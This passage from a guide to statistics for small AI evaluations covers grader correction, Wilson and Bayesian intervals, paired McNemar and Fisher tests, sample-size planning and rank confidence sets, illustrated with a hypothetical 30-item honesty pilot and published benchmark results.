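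With only 120 responses, the evaluator can have people grade all of them and use those grades directly. For A's 30 responses, that gives a standard error of 7.9 points. If she used the same 30 human grades only to correct the model grader, the standard error would be 9.3 points, even if the model grader scored an unlimited number of further responses.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven model graders they assessed was accurate enough to improve on human grading alone. On AlpacaEval, which is easier to grade, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can give a more precise result than the human grades alone.

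Hand-grading also lets her fill the empty row for grader error in model C's uncertainty budget. Suppose two people grade C's 30 responses and cannot agree on how to grade three of them. C's score could then be up to 5 points from the midpoint of its possible range, which gives a standard uncertainty of 2.9 points. Including this raises the combined uncertainty for generalised accuracy only from 12.7 to 13.0 points, but the new figure does not cover any misreading of the rule that both graders share.

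A researcher can run the model grader on the pilot responses to see whether it is worth using in the main test. Checking it properly would take far more work. If the grader had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and passed 70% of a model's responses, checking it on 100 truly passing and 100 truly failing responses would still leave a 95% interval about 17 points wide for the model's true pass rate, even with unlimited test responses. The researcher would need a sample of that size for each model.

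## Putting an interval around a score from few items

Suppose people have graded all 120 honesty responses by hand and confirmed the four models' totals. The evaluator wants to publish a range beside each score so that readers don't take model A's 80% as exact. With only 30 items per model, the range depends on which formula she uses, and the usual one is unreliable.

### Why the usual formula fails on small tests

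The usual 95% interval is

score ± 1.96 × standard error

For a pass/fail test with one run per item, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of items. Model A's standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or 7.3 points, so its interval runs from 66% to 94%.

The 1.96 comes from the bell-shaped normal distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results is approximately normal, even when each result is only a pass or a fail. This is not guaranteed for the average of a few results. The formula also estimates the standard error from the observed score, which works worst when the score is near 0% or 100%.

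If a model passes all 30 items, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval becomes 100% ± 0, which wrongly implies that the model would pass every further item. If it passes 27, 28 or 29 items, the interval extends past 100%.

Both faults occur in real results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, calculated intervals for a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. On both, some of the usual intervals had no width and others extended outside the range from 0% to 100%.

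#### How often the interval contains the true value

A third fault concerns coverage, which is how often an interval actually contains the true value. A 95% interval should do so 95% of the time. Nobody can check this on a real test because the true value is unknown, so Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests. They drew 100 true accuracies at random from 0% to 100% and generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at each of four test sizes. Across these 80,000 simulated tests, they counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy.

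With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues show the results for smaller tests as graphs, with coverage falling further below the target. Their set-up is simple enough to work out those averages exactly:

| Items | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 30 | 87% |
| 100 | 92.5% (simulated) |

Most of the shortfall on the smallest tests comes from intervals with no width. When true accuracies are spread evenly, every possible number of passes is equally likely, so half of all three-item tests end with zero or three passes and produce such an interval. These averages include very easy and very hard tests, and the usual interval does better when the true accuracy is near 50%.

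The bootstrap, a popular alternative, also had poor coverage. It repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much the average changes. If the model passed every item, there are no failures to draw, so the interval again has no width.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated items that come in groups, like the five items in each honesty scenario. On small tests, neither the usual formula nor the adjusted standard error that Miller recommends for such groups had the right coverage. A Bayesian method that allows for groups did, but the comparison favoured it because the simulations drew the strength of the grouping from the same distribution that the method assumed.

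### Two better intervals

Edwin Wilson published an alternative in 1927. With z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The usual formula calculates one standard error from the observed score. For a perfect score, that standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. Wilson's interval instead contains every true rate that is compatible with the observed score, using the standard error that each rate would produce. A true rate of 95% would leave some chance of failure on each item, so its standard error is above zero, and a perfect score on 30 items gives an interval of 89% to 100%.

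The other method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which true rates are plausible before the test. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, then after s passes on n items the plausible rates follow

Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s)

The 95% credible interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of this distribution, which is Beta(25, 7) for model A. Most statistical software can calculate these percentiles. If the prior and the other assumptions are right, the interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate. An ordinary confidence interval does not have this interpretation.

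| Model | Score | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 66–94% | 63–90% |
| B | 73% | 58–89% | 56–86% |
| C | 70% | 54–86% | 52–83% |
| D | 60% | 42–78% | 42–75% |

For models A and D, the Beta method gives the same intervals as Wilson's, to the nearest percentage point. Wilson's intervals are slightly narrower than the usual ones here, but they lie lower because the formula moves their centres towards 50%. The usual interval can therefore miss the true value because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place.

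Another method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, guarantees coverage of at least 95% when items are independent. For A, the interval runs from 61% to 92%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval or the Beta method because Clopper-Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary.

The main simulation also favored the Beta method because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method's prior assumes. The simulation was therefore repeated with accuracies concentrated near 50%, near 83% and near 17%. On small tests, the Beta intervals became wider than necessary, but their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the usual intervals. An evaluator with no good information about a model beforehand loses little by using the uniform prior.

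#### When the simpler formula is good enough

Miller recommends the usual formula, with good reason for large tests. In one of his invented examples, a model scores 65.5% on 5,000 questions, and the ends of the usual interval differ from those of Wilson's by less than 0.02 percentage points. The usual formula also works for tests that award partial credit, which Wilson's formula and the simple Beta method can't handle. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for large tests unless the sampling or the score is complicated.

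Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual formula works with thousands of items, but they argue that no one can say in advance how many are enough and that the better methods take no more effort. Large tests also contain small ones. When they wrote, FrontierMath had about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. The usual formula might work for the total score but still fail for the category scores.

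The honesty pilot has the same problem, because each part has only 15 items. Model A passed 14 of the 15 in Part 1, which gives a usual interval of 81% to 106% and a Wilson interval of 70% to 99%.

### No failures in 30 tries

The choice of formula matters most when a safety test finds nothing. Suppose the evaluator gives a model 30 prompts that might lead to harmful output, and it produces none. The usual formula gives a harm rate of 0% ± 0. With Wilson's formula, the upper limit after no harmful outputs is

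z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / 33.84 = 11.4%

The Beta method gives 11.2%. So 30 clean responses are compatible with a model that responds harmfully to about one such prompt in nine.

A direct calculation supports Wilson's upper limit of about 11% for a pilot with 30 clean responses out of 30. If the true rate of harmful responses were 11%, the chance of 30 clean responses would be 0.89³⁰, or about 3%. If the rate were 5%, the chance would be 21%, so about one pilot in five would produce no harmful responses even though the model responds harmfully to one prompt in 20. The evaluator would need about 380 clean responses, with no harmful ones, to bring Wilson's upper limit down to 1%.

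She should report the result as "no harmful output in 30 prompts (95% interval 0–11%)". The interval also requires 30 different prompts. If she ran one prompt 30 times, it would describe only that prompt. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayesian methods to such questions, including how readily a model produces harmful output.

### Borrowing information between very small tests

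Some tests are much smaller than 30 items, partly because one attempt at an agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. A model that passes four items out of five has a Wilson interval of 38% to 96%. An evaluator with several small groups of items, though, can estimate their pass rates together, so that each group adds some information about the others.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for doing this. It uses hierarchical Bayesian models, which follow the structure of the data, such as items within subjects and subjects within a test. A simple version has two parts:

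passes in group j ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The first line describes the number of passes in a group of nⱼ items that share a pass rate pⱼ. In the second line, the groups' pass rates, converted to log-odds, vary around a common average μ with a standard deviation of σ. The software estimates every pⱼ together with μ and σ.

This moves each group's estimate towards the common average, an adjustment statisticians call partial pooling. Estimates for groups with few items move furthest. If the groups seem very similar, σ is small and all the estimates move a long way, but if they seem very different, σ is large and each estimate stays close to the group's own score.

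Partial pooling assumes the groups are similar enough to treat as examples of one population. The evaluator also has to choose priors for μ and σ. Luettgau and colleagues accept that this choice is partly subjective, but point out that stating a prior openly lets others criticize it. They also recommend checking what results the priors predict before fitting the model.

#### When the assumption is wrong

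One of their examples shows how much a prior can matter. They estimated the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Their prior for σ made any value above 0.3 very unlikely, which amounts to assuming that the two subjects are about equally hard. But the model scored about 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a difference of 1.8 in log-odds. With about 8,000 responses, the data easily overrode the prior, and the estimates were accurate.

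A pilot doesn't have 8,000 responses. Model A passed 14 of 15 items in Part 1 of the honesty test and 10 of 15 in Part 2. A rough calculation, with σ fixed and no prior information about μ, gives these estimates:

| Assumed spread between parts | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 93% | 67% |
| σ = 1 | 89% | 71% |
| σ = 0.1 | 80% | 80% |

If the two parts measure the same thing and are equally hard, the last row may be the best estimate, because the difference between their scores would be mostly chance. If they measure different things, that difference is the pilot's most useful result, and the last row doesn't show it. Fifteen items per part are too few to tell which is true, so the evaluator should report how the estimates change under several reasonable priors.

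The assumed distribution of passes can also be wrong. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a shorter account of the framework, reports that on GAIA, the test of general assistance, models always solved some tasks and never solved others. The binomial distribution in the first line fits such data badly because it assumes one pass rate for the whole group. A beta-binomial version, which allows the rates to vary, fitted better. Comparing versions this way can expose a bad assumption if there are enough data.

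*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that, in an agent test, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that accounts for groups. This stability is an advantage when there is little data, but stable estimates aren't always accurate, because a strong prior keeps an estimate stable even when the prior is wrong.

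Luettgau and colleagues also suggest treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is risky for pilots. A model that passes four items out of five has an interval of 38% to 96%, which contains the intervals of all four models in the honesty pilot. The rule would treat that model as equivalent to both A and D only because so little is known about it.

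### Bars of one standard error

A chart can mislead readers by showing only part of a well-calculated interval. AI companies often draw bars that extend one standard error either side of a score. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo explains that such a bar has only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, though many readers assume it almost certainly does. On a large test, a 95% interval is about twice as wide as this bar.

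In the honesty pilot, one-standard-error bars would run from 73% to 87% for A and from 51% to 69% for D, so a reader would see a clear gap between them. The 95% Wilson intervals, 63% to 90% for A and 42% to 75% for D, overlap by 12 percentage points. Overlap is a poor test of whether two models differ, but the gap between the one-standard-error bars exists only because those bars are so short.

Luettgau and colleagues compare their 95% Bayesian intervals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with error bars of one standard error, which are roughly 68% intervals, and conclude that the conventional bars are misleadingly narrow. Most of the difference in width comes from the different confidence levels, not from the Bayesian method. The usual 95% intervals for the same data would be about 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, almost the same as theirs.

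Labels are often missing as well. Arawjo found that Scale AI gave its averages with an unexplained "±", and that Anthropic described how it had resampled its data without saying whether its error bars showed standard errors or 95% intervals. He recommends labelled 95% intervals, ideally with shading that fades out towards the ends of a 99.9% interval so that the edge doesn't look like a hard limit. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a paper on evalstats, asks whether people would still ignore uncertainty when making decisions if the intervals were well calibrated, but did not test this with users.

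### A wide interval from a large test

Arawjo found only one report that used 95% intervals for its error bars, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It tracks each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the model's time horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, so the upper end is more than six times the lower.

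The interval is this wide even though METR used 228 tasks and normally runs each six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Only five of the tasks take a person 16 hours or more. For a model that succeeds at most shorter tasks, the crossing point therefore falls where there is hardly any data, and its position depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

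Adding more long tasks would narrow the interval, while more attempts at short tasks would hardly help. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, it raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR (2026) reports that this gave significantly narrower intervals for recent models. METR still labels every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable, so the "at least" is an essential part of the estimate for Mythos Preview.

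### What the interval leaves out

The interval of 8.5 to 55 hours doesn't cover uncertainty about how the curve was modelled and fitted. In March 2026, METR (2026) tried other reasonable ways of modelling the same kind of data. Most lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models, and many raised the time horizons at 80% reliability. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that month. Intervals calculated with the faulty method could not have allowed for that mistake.

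The interval also does not cover other kinds of work. In a January post on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. We would learn nothing more about such tasks from a narrower interval for Mythos Preview.

The Wilson intervals for the honesty pilot also leave out some sources of uncertainty. They describe accuracy on other items like these 30, and they assume that the items are independent. A rough adjustment for the shared scenarios, again assuming a correlation of 0.3, widens A's interval to 54–93% and D's to 35–81%. The wider intervals still don't account for the wording of the instructions, any misreading of the pass rule that the graders share, or the chance that the evaluator's scenarios are unlike real conversations. They also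 don't show whether the two parts measure honesty at all.

For accuracy on these exact items, the Wilson interval is too wide, and she would need repeated runs to calculate a narrower one.

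## Comparing two models and planning the sample size

Model A's 95% interval of 63% to 90% overlaps model D's interval of 42% to 75%, but this overlap doesn't mean that the pilot found no real difference between them. To compare the two models, the evaluator needs an interval or a test for the difference between their scores.

### Why overlap is the wrong test

Suppose two models are tested on separate sets of items, and each score has a standard error of s. Their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the scores are 2 × 1.96s = 3.92s apart. But the two errors are unlikely to be large in opposite directions at once, so the standard error of the difference is √(s² + s²), or about 1.41s. The 95% interval around the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds 1.96 × 1.41s, or about 2.77s. If the gap is between 2.77s and 3.92s, the two models' intervals overlap even though the difference is statistically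 significant.

Two 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the p-value for the difference is below 0.05. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, where a test of the difference gives p = 0.03. But if two 95% intervals based on the same assumptions don't overlap, the p-value for the difference is always below 0.05.

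### Comparing the models item by item

Comparing separate intervals also ignores the fact that A and D took the same items. A passed 24 and D passed 18, but those totals are compatible with very different sets of answers:

| Items only A passed | Items only D passed | p-value (exact McNemar test) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.24 |

In the first row, A passes every item D passes and six more. In the last row, the models' results often differ, and A passes two-thirds of the items on which they differ, which is weaker evidence that A is better. The evaluator can't tell these cases apart from the totals, so she has to keep each model's result on every item.

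Her records match the middle row. Both models passed the same 16 items and failed the same four. The other ten items are discordant, meaning one model passed and the other failed.

The exact version of the test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947 uses only the discordant items. If the two models were equally good, each discordant item would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of at least eight heads in ten tosses is (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or 5.5%. D could just as easily have been ahead, so the evaluator doubles this to get p = 0.11. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses the same calculation to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B.

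She can also calculate an interval for the gap. Miller recommends taking the difference between the two models' results on each item and finding the standard error of those differences. For pass/fail items with one run each, this is approximately

standard error = √[(discordance − gap²) / n]

where discordance is the share of items that are discordant. For A and D it is √[(0.333 − 0.04)/30], or 9.9 points. The usual 95% interval for A's 20-point lead therefore runs from 0.6 to 39.4 points, or roughly 0 to 40.

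If A and D had taken different items, the standard error would have been 11.5 points and the interval would have included zero. Pairing helps when the same items are hard for both models, because item difficulty then cancels out of the difference between their scores. Item difficulty is only weakly correlated between A and D (0.27), so the benefit here is small, but it is often larger. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) made 40 comparisons between open models on public tests and found that a paired analysis typically needed fewer than half as many items as an unpaired one.

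### When the interval and the test disagree

The interval for A's lead just excludes zero, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.04, but the exact test gives 0.11. Other versions of McNemar's test fall in between:

| Method | p-value for A against D |
|---|---|
| Usual interval for the gap | 0.04 |
| McNemar's test with a normal approximation | 0.06 |
| Mid-p McNemar test | 0.07 |
| Exact McNemar test | 0.11 |

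Part of the disagreement comes from the standard error. The interval uses the standard error for a true gap of 20 points, the value observed, while McNemar's test uses the one for a true gap of zero, which is slightly larger, at 10.5 points.

The rest comes from having so few discordant items, which makes the exact p-value change in large jumps that a normal approximation smooths over. With ten discordant items, a split of eight to two gives an exact p-value of 0.11, and the next possible split, nine to one, gives 0.02. An evaluator who requires p < 0.05 therefore needs a split of at least nine to one, and she would declare a false difference only about 2% of the time.

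Because it is so conservative, the exact test is likely to miss real differences. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated how often each version of the test would give a significant result when the two success rates were equal. With 10 to 30 pairs, the exact test did so less than 1% of the time on average, against a target of 5%. They advise against ever using it and recommend the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. The mid-p test's false positive rate is not guaranteed to stay below 5%, but it did in all 9,595 scenarios they examined.

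For A and D, all the versions of McNemar's test give the same result at the 5% level. Only the usual interval excludes zero, and it is the least trustworthy method here. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that such intervals for paired comparisons contain the true difference too rarely on small tests. The pair is therefore unresolved, meaning that the data don't establish which model is better at the stated error rate. But a single item could have changed this result. If D had failed one of the two items that only it passed, the exact p-value would have been 0.04. The evaluator should therefore choose her test before she sees the results.

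Even a very large evaluation can produce a borderline result. Kotawala reports a gap of 0.46 points between Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,042 items, with a p-value of 0.049 from the normal approximation and 0.054 from the exact test. The difference between these p-values is too small to justify changing one's opinion of the two models, even though they fall on either side of 0.05.

#### Does the pilot favour A anyway?

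A Bayesian might object that the evaluator is ignoring information that seems sufficient to rank A and D. If every possible split of discordant items is equally plausible beforehand, a split of eight to two gives about a 97% probability that A is better than D.

The evaluator can report that the evidence favours A. But the 97% depends on a prior under which winning nearly every disagreement is no less plausible than winning half of them. Someone who expects the models to be similar, with A's long-run share of the disagreements probably between 29% and 71%, would get about 87%. Both figures also assume that the items are independent, although the honesty items share scenarios. The evaluator is also comparing A and D because they came first and last of four, which makes a large gap between them less surprising.

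### An unresolved difference is not equality

It would be just as wrong to report that A and D are equally honest, because the data are compatible with almost no gap and with a gap of nearly 40 points. As Greenland and colleagues explain, a large p-value shows only that the data would not be unusual if there were no difference. The same data might also not be unusual if there were a large difference.

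To show that two models are practically equal, the evaluator has to decide beforehand what difference is negligible, then collect enough data for the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within that margin. If the margin is 5 points either way, the models are truly equal and 20% of items are discordant, she needs about 840 items for an 80% chance of showing this, and thirty items can't establish equality at that margin.

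### Ten runs each on a simulated network

Evaluators of AI agents often have even less data. In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results from "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten.

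These results are unpaired because, although both models faced the same network, one model's fourth attempt has no connection to the other's fourth attempt. Fisher's exact test suits unpaired results like these. The two models together succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. If the model made no difference, those nine successes would be divided at random between the two groups of ten, and a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about 37% of the time.

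Fisher's test is cautious, as Bowyer and colleagues note, but a less cautious method also does not show that either model is better. A 95% interval for the difference, calculated with a formula that Robert Newcombe published in 1998, runs from 12 percentage points in GPT-5.5's favour to 60 in Mythos Preview's. GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts, so Mythos Preview would have needed nine successes for Fisher's test to give a p-value below 0.05. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, UK AISI would need about 40 attempts by each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

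The results are much more informative about each model separately than about how the two compare. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can complete the attack under the test conditions, and both models succeeded several times. Their success rates are uncertain, with Wilson intervals of 31% to 83% for Mythos Preview and 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5. For someone who wants to know whether such attacks are now possible without human help, the successes matter more than which model had more of them.

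The test conditions limit even this conclusion. The simulated network had no active defences, and the models started with access to it. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt and expects a larger allowance to improve performance further. More attempts on this network wouldn't show how the models perform on other networks.

The model version tested matters too. Mythos Preview's six successes came from a newer version than the one UK AISI reported on earlier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some evaluators tested an early version whose cyber abilities were very close to GPT-5.5's, which led to disagreement about whether Mythos Preview was better.

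Charts of such results also need care. In an earlier chart of the same attack, UK AISI shaded the range between each model's best and worst attempts. That range tends to widen with more attempts, whereas a 95% interval for an average tends to narrow. The number of attempts also varied, with some models having an average of ten at every token allowance and others having 15 at lower allowances and five at higher ones.

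### How many items the main study needs

The honesty evaluator can avoid another unresolved comparison by calculating the sample size before she runs the main study. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power and a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists.

To detect a gap at the 5% level, its estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Putting the paired standard error into this condition and solving for the number of items gives

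items needed ≈ 7.85 × (discordance − gap²) / gap²

where 7.85 is 2.80² before rounding. This is the pass/fail version of a formula that Miller and Kotawala both give. For a 5-point gap with 20% discordance, it is 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0025)/0.0025, or about 620 items. Smaller gaps need far more:

| True gap | Items needed at 20% discordance | Items needed at 33% discordance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,740 | 2,900 |
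| 5 points | 620 | 1,040 |
| 10 points | 150 | 250 |
| 20 points | 31 | 58 |

With 20% discordance, 30 items are enough to detect only gaps of about 20 points, where virtually every discordant item favours the same model. Even that is optimistic for such a small sample, because if the true gap were 20 points and every disagreement favoured the better model, the exact test would detect the difference only 57% of the time.

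Much larger tests can also be too small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) examined MRPC, a paraphrase test with 1,725 items, and estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 1.6 points for the test to have 80% power. Papers that claimed record results on MRPC reported an average improvement of only 0.6 points, and the models they improved on were weaker than the current best.

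#### Estimating the discordance

To plan the sample size, the evaluator needs to know how often the models disagree, and a pilot can provide an estimate. Her estimate is rough, because 10 discordant items out of 30 give a Wilson interval of 19% to 51% for the discordance rate. Detecting a 5-point gap could therefore take from about 600 to 1,600 items. She can plan for a number near the top of that range, or treat the first part of the main study as an internal pilot and re-estimate the discordance rate from it.

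Running each item several times would reduce the required sample size, because some disagreement between two models is only run-to-run variation. Model C passes eight of the honesty items half the time, so two runs of the test would give different results on about four items. Averaging several runs per item removes much of this variation. The evaluator then has to use the paired standard error on the averages instead of McNemar's test, which needs a single pass or fail for each item. In Miller's example with 198 items, going from one run per item to ten reduces the smallest gap the comparison can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

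Shared scenarios increase the required sample size if a model's lead varies from one scenario to another. Kotawala compared two models that ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. They differed by 6.6 points, and a calculation that treated the questions as independent put the number needed to detect a gap of that size at 432. But much of the gap came from particular subjects, and allowing for this raised the number to 13,621, more than the test contains.

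The design effect also applies to the honesty test, but it uses the correlation between score differences within a scenario instead of the correlation between scores. This correlation may be smaller, because a scenario's difficulty cancels out when it is equally hard for both models. With five items per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the number of items needed to detect a 5-point gap at 20% discordance would rise from 620 to about 870.

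### Why the observed gap can't be the planning gap

The formula also needs a gap between the models. If the evaluator uses the pilot's gap of 20 points, with 33% discordance, the formula gives a sample size of only 58 items. She shouldn't use that figure. The interval for A's lead runs from almost zero to 40 points, and she noticed this pair because its gap was the largest. Clinical researchers shouldn't plan a trial around the effect they saw in a pilot, for much the same reason.

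If the true gap is 5 points, she would have only about a 10% chance of detecting it with 58 items. The observed gap would have to reach nearly 15 points to count as a difference, so any lead she detected would be about three times the true gap or more. About one in 25 detected leads would put the wrong model ahead. Card and colleagues warn that studies with low power can exaggerate differences and reverse their direction.

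She also learns nothing by calculating the pilot's power from its own observed gap, because, as Greenland and colleagues explain, the result is only another form of the p-value. Kotawala puts observed gaps into the sample-size formula for a different purpose, to check whether a leaderboard has enough items to detect gaps as large as those it displays. Of 40 comparisons, 11 failed this check, including all seven with gaps of 2 points or less. Failing the check doesn't show that two models are equal, and the check is stricter than requiring p < 0.05.

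The planning gap should be the smallest difference that would change someone's decision. If a company would switch models for a 10-point improvement in honesty but not for a 5-point one, the evaluator should plan for 10 points. That requires about 140 to 390 items, depending on the discordance. If she can't run that many, she can still describe each model separately.

Earlier data can be useful if there is enough of it. Card and colleagues found that on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the gaps between models on a set of practice questions correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with the gaps on the final test. Both sets were large and contained the same kind of question, whereas the honesty pilot has 30 items, and the evaluator may rewrite some of them.

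### When a pilot can settle a comparison

A small test is enough to distinguish two models when one passes nearly everything and the other fails nearly everything. If one model passed all 30 honesty items and the other passed two, all 28 discordant items would favour the first, and the exact p-value would be less than one in 100 million.

The result would remain statistically significant even if the evaluator allowed for shared scenarios by treating each of the six as a single observation and recording only which model did better in it. The first model would do better in all six, which gives a p-value of 2/64, or 0.03. Similarly, if one model completed a simulated attack in all ten attempts and another in none, Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

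Such a pilot would establish which model does better on items like these, with this harness and this grader, but not whether the model that passed is more honest. The model that failed 28 items may have been unable to open the documents. Kotawala likewise points out that a benchmark can have enough items to separate two models and still fail to measure the property it is named for.

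## Why ranks are less certain than scores

A ranking of the four honesty models depends on six pairwise comparisons, and a model's place can change because of another model's result. Suppose a rerun of the pilot moved each total by at most two items, or about 7 points. Few readers would mind an error of that size in a score, but it could change the ranking a lot. Model C, which passed 21 items the first time, could finish first, with 23 items to A's 22 and B's 21, or last, with 19 to D's 20.

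If θ stands for a model's true score, the rank of model j is

rank of j = 1 + the number of models k with θₖ > θⱼ

Each comparison with another model adds either one or nothing to a model's rank, so ranks change in whole steps, while scores change gradually. A small error doesn't affect the order of two models whose scores are far apart, but it can move a model down several places when several scores are close together.

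### League tables of schools and hospitals

Statisticians faced this problem in the 1990s, when public bodies began to compare schools and hospitals. *League Tables and Their Limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996) argued that such comparisons must account for statistical uncertainty. It also called for suitable baseline measures, since a school that admits stronger pupils may get better results without teaching better. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) describes the 1996 paper's use of hierarchical models as an early attempt to carry the uncertainty in each institution's result through to its rank.

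Marshall and Spiegelhalter later examined live birth rates in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* and called institutional ranks "extremely unreliable statistical summaries of performance". They warned that a table may unfairly penalise or credit clinics with few cases, whose rates vary most by chance. *Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal intensive care units* followed nine units for six years. The units' ranks had wide, overlapping intervals and fluctuated substantially from year to year.

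AI evaluators can give every model the same items, which is an advantage over researchers who compare hospitals, since no two hospitals treat the same patients. But this doesn't help with models so similar that the test has too few items to tell them apart.

### Building a confidence set for a rank

A rank confidence set contains every rank that the data do not rule out for a model, at a stated error rate. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) develops a general way to construct one. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) explains the steps and provides software for them.

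The evaluator first calculates an interval for the difference between every pair of models she wants to compare:

difference ± c × standard error of the difference

If the whole interval is above zero, the first model is resolved as better. If the whole interval is below zero, it is resolved as worse. She then counts. With p models in total, the rank set for model j runs from

1 + (number of models resolved as better than j)

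to

p − (number of models resolved as worse than j)

The value of c must be larger when there are more comparisons. For a single comparison, it is 1.96. If the evaluator used 1.96 for every pair among four equally good models with independent errors of the same size, she would find at least one false difference about 20% of the time. To avoid this, the software simulates random errors with the same sizes and correlations as those in the real scores. It records the largest standardised difference in each simulation and sets c at the value that 95% of these differences fall below.

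The size of c depends on whether the reader wants to know the rank of one model or of all of them. For one model, named in advance, c only has to cover that model's comparisons with the others. With four models whose errors are equal and independent, it is about 2.35. Chetverikov and colleagues call the resulting set of ranks a marginal confidence set. A simultaneous confidence set covers the true ranks of all the models at once, so c has to allow for all six pairs and rises to about 2.57.

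A reader who asks about model A because it came first has used the data to choose the model, and so needs the simultaneous version. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) likewise note in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* that marginal coverage is not enough for selecting a model after ranking. With c at 1.96, the usual interval for A's lead over D runs from 0.6 to 39.4 points, which just excludes zero. With c at 2.57, it would run from about −5 to 45, which includes zero.

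#### The United Kingdom in PISA

A rank can be much less certain than the score behind it, as PISA, an international study of 15-year-olds, shows. Chetverikov and colleagues used its 2018 mathematics results for 37 countries. The scores are precise; Canada's, for example, was 512 with a standard error of 2.4 points.

The United Kingdom ranked 13th, but the marginal 95% confidence set for its rank runs from 7th to 23rd. At that confidence level, six countries rank above it and 14 below, while the other 16 could be on either side. A separate calculation found 12 countries that could be among the true top five.

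Ranks are more certain at the ends of the table. The simultaneous set for Colombia contains only 37th place, and those for Mexico and Chile contain two places each, while Germany's runs from 7th to 24th. Mogstad and colleagues found a similar contrast among areas of the United States, which they ranked by how far children's incomes depend on their parents'. The rank sets for the 50 most populous commuting zones were small, but the rankings became much less informative when the researchers included every zone or used smaller areas such as counties. Adding entries with similar or poorly measured scores makes a ranking less certain, even if the existing scores stay the same.

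### Every honesty model could hold any rank

These methods are only reliable with large samples, so the evaluator should use exact tests for her 30 items. Chetverikov and colleagues describe a comparable method for opinion polls that is valid at any sample size. It compares two parties using only the respondents who chose one of them, much as the paired test for two models uses only the items where their results differ.

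To test all six pairs, she can apply Holm's correction. She orders the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be at most 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. If it passes, the next must be at most 0.05/5, and so on. At the first failure, she stops and treats that pair and the remaining ones as unresolved.

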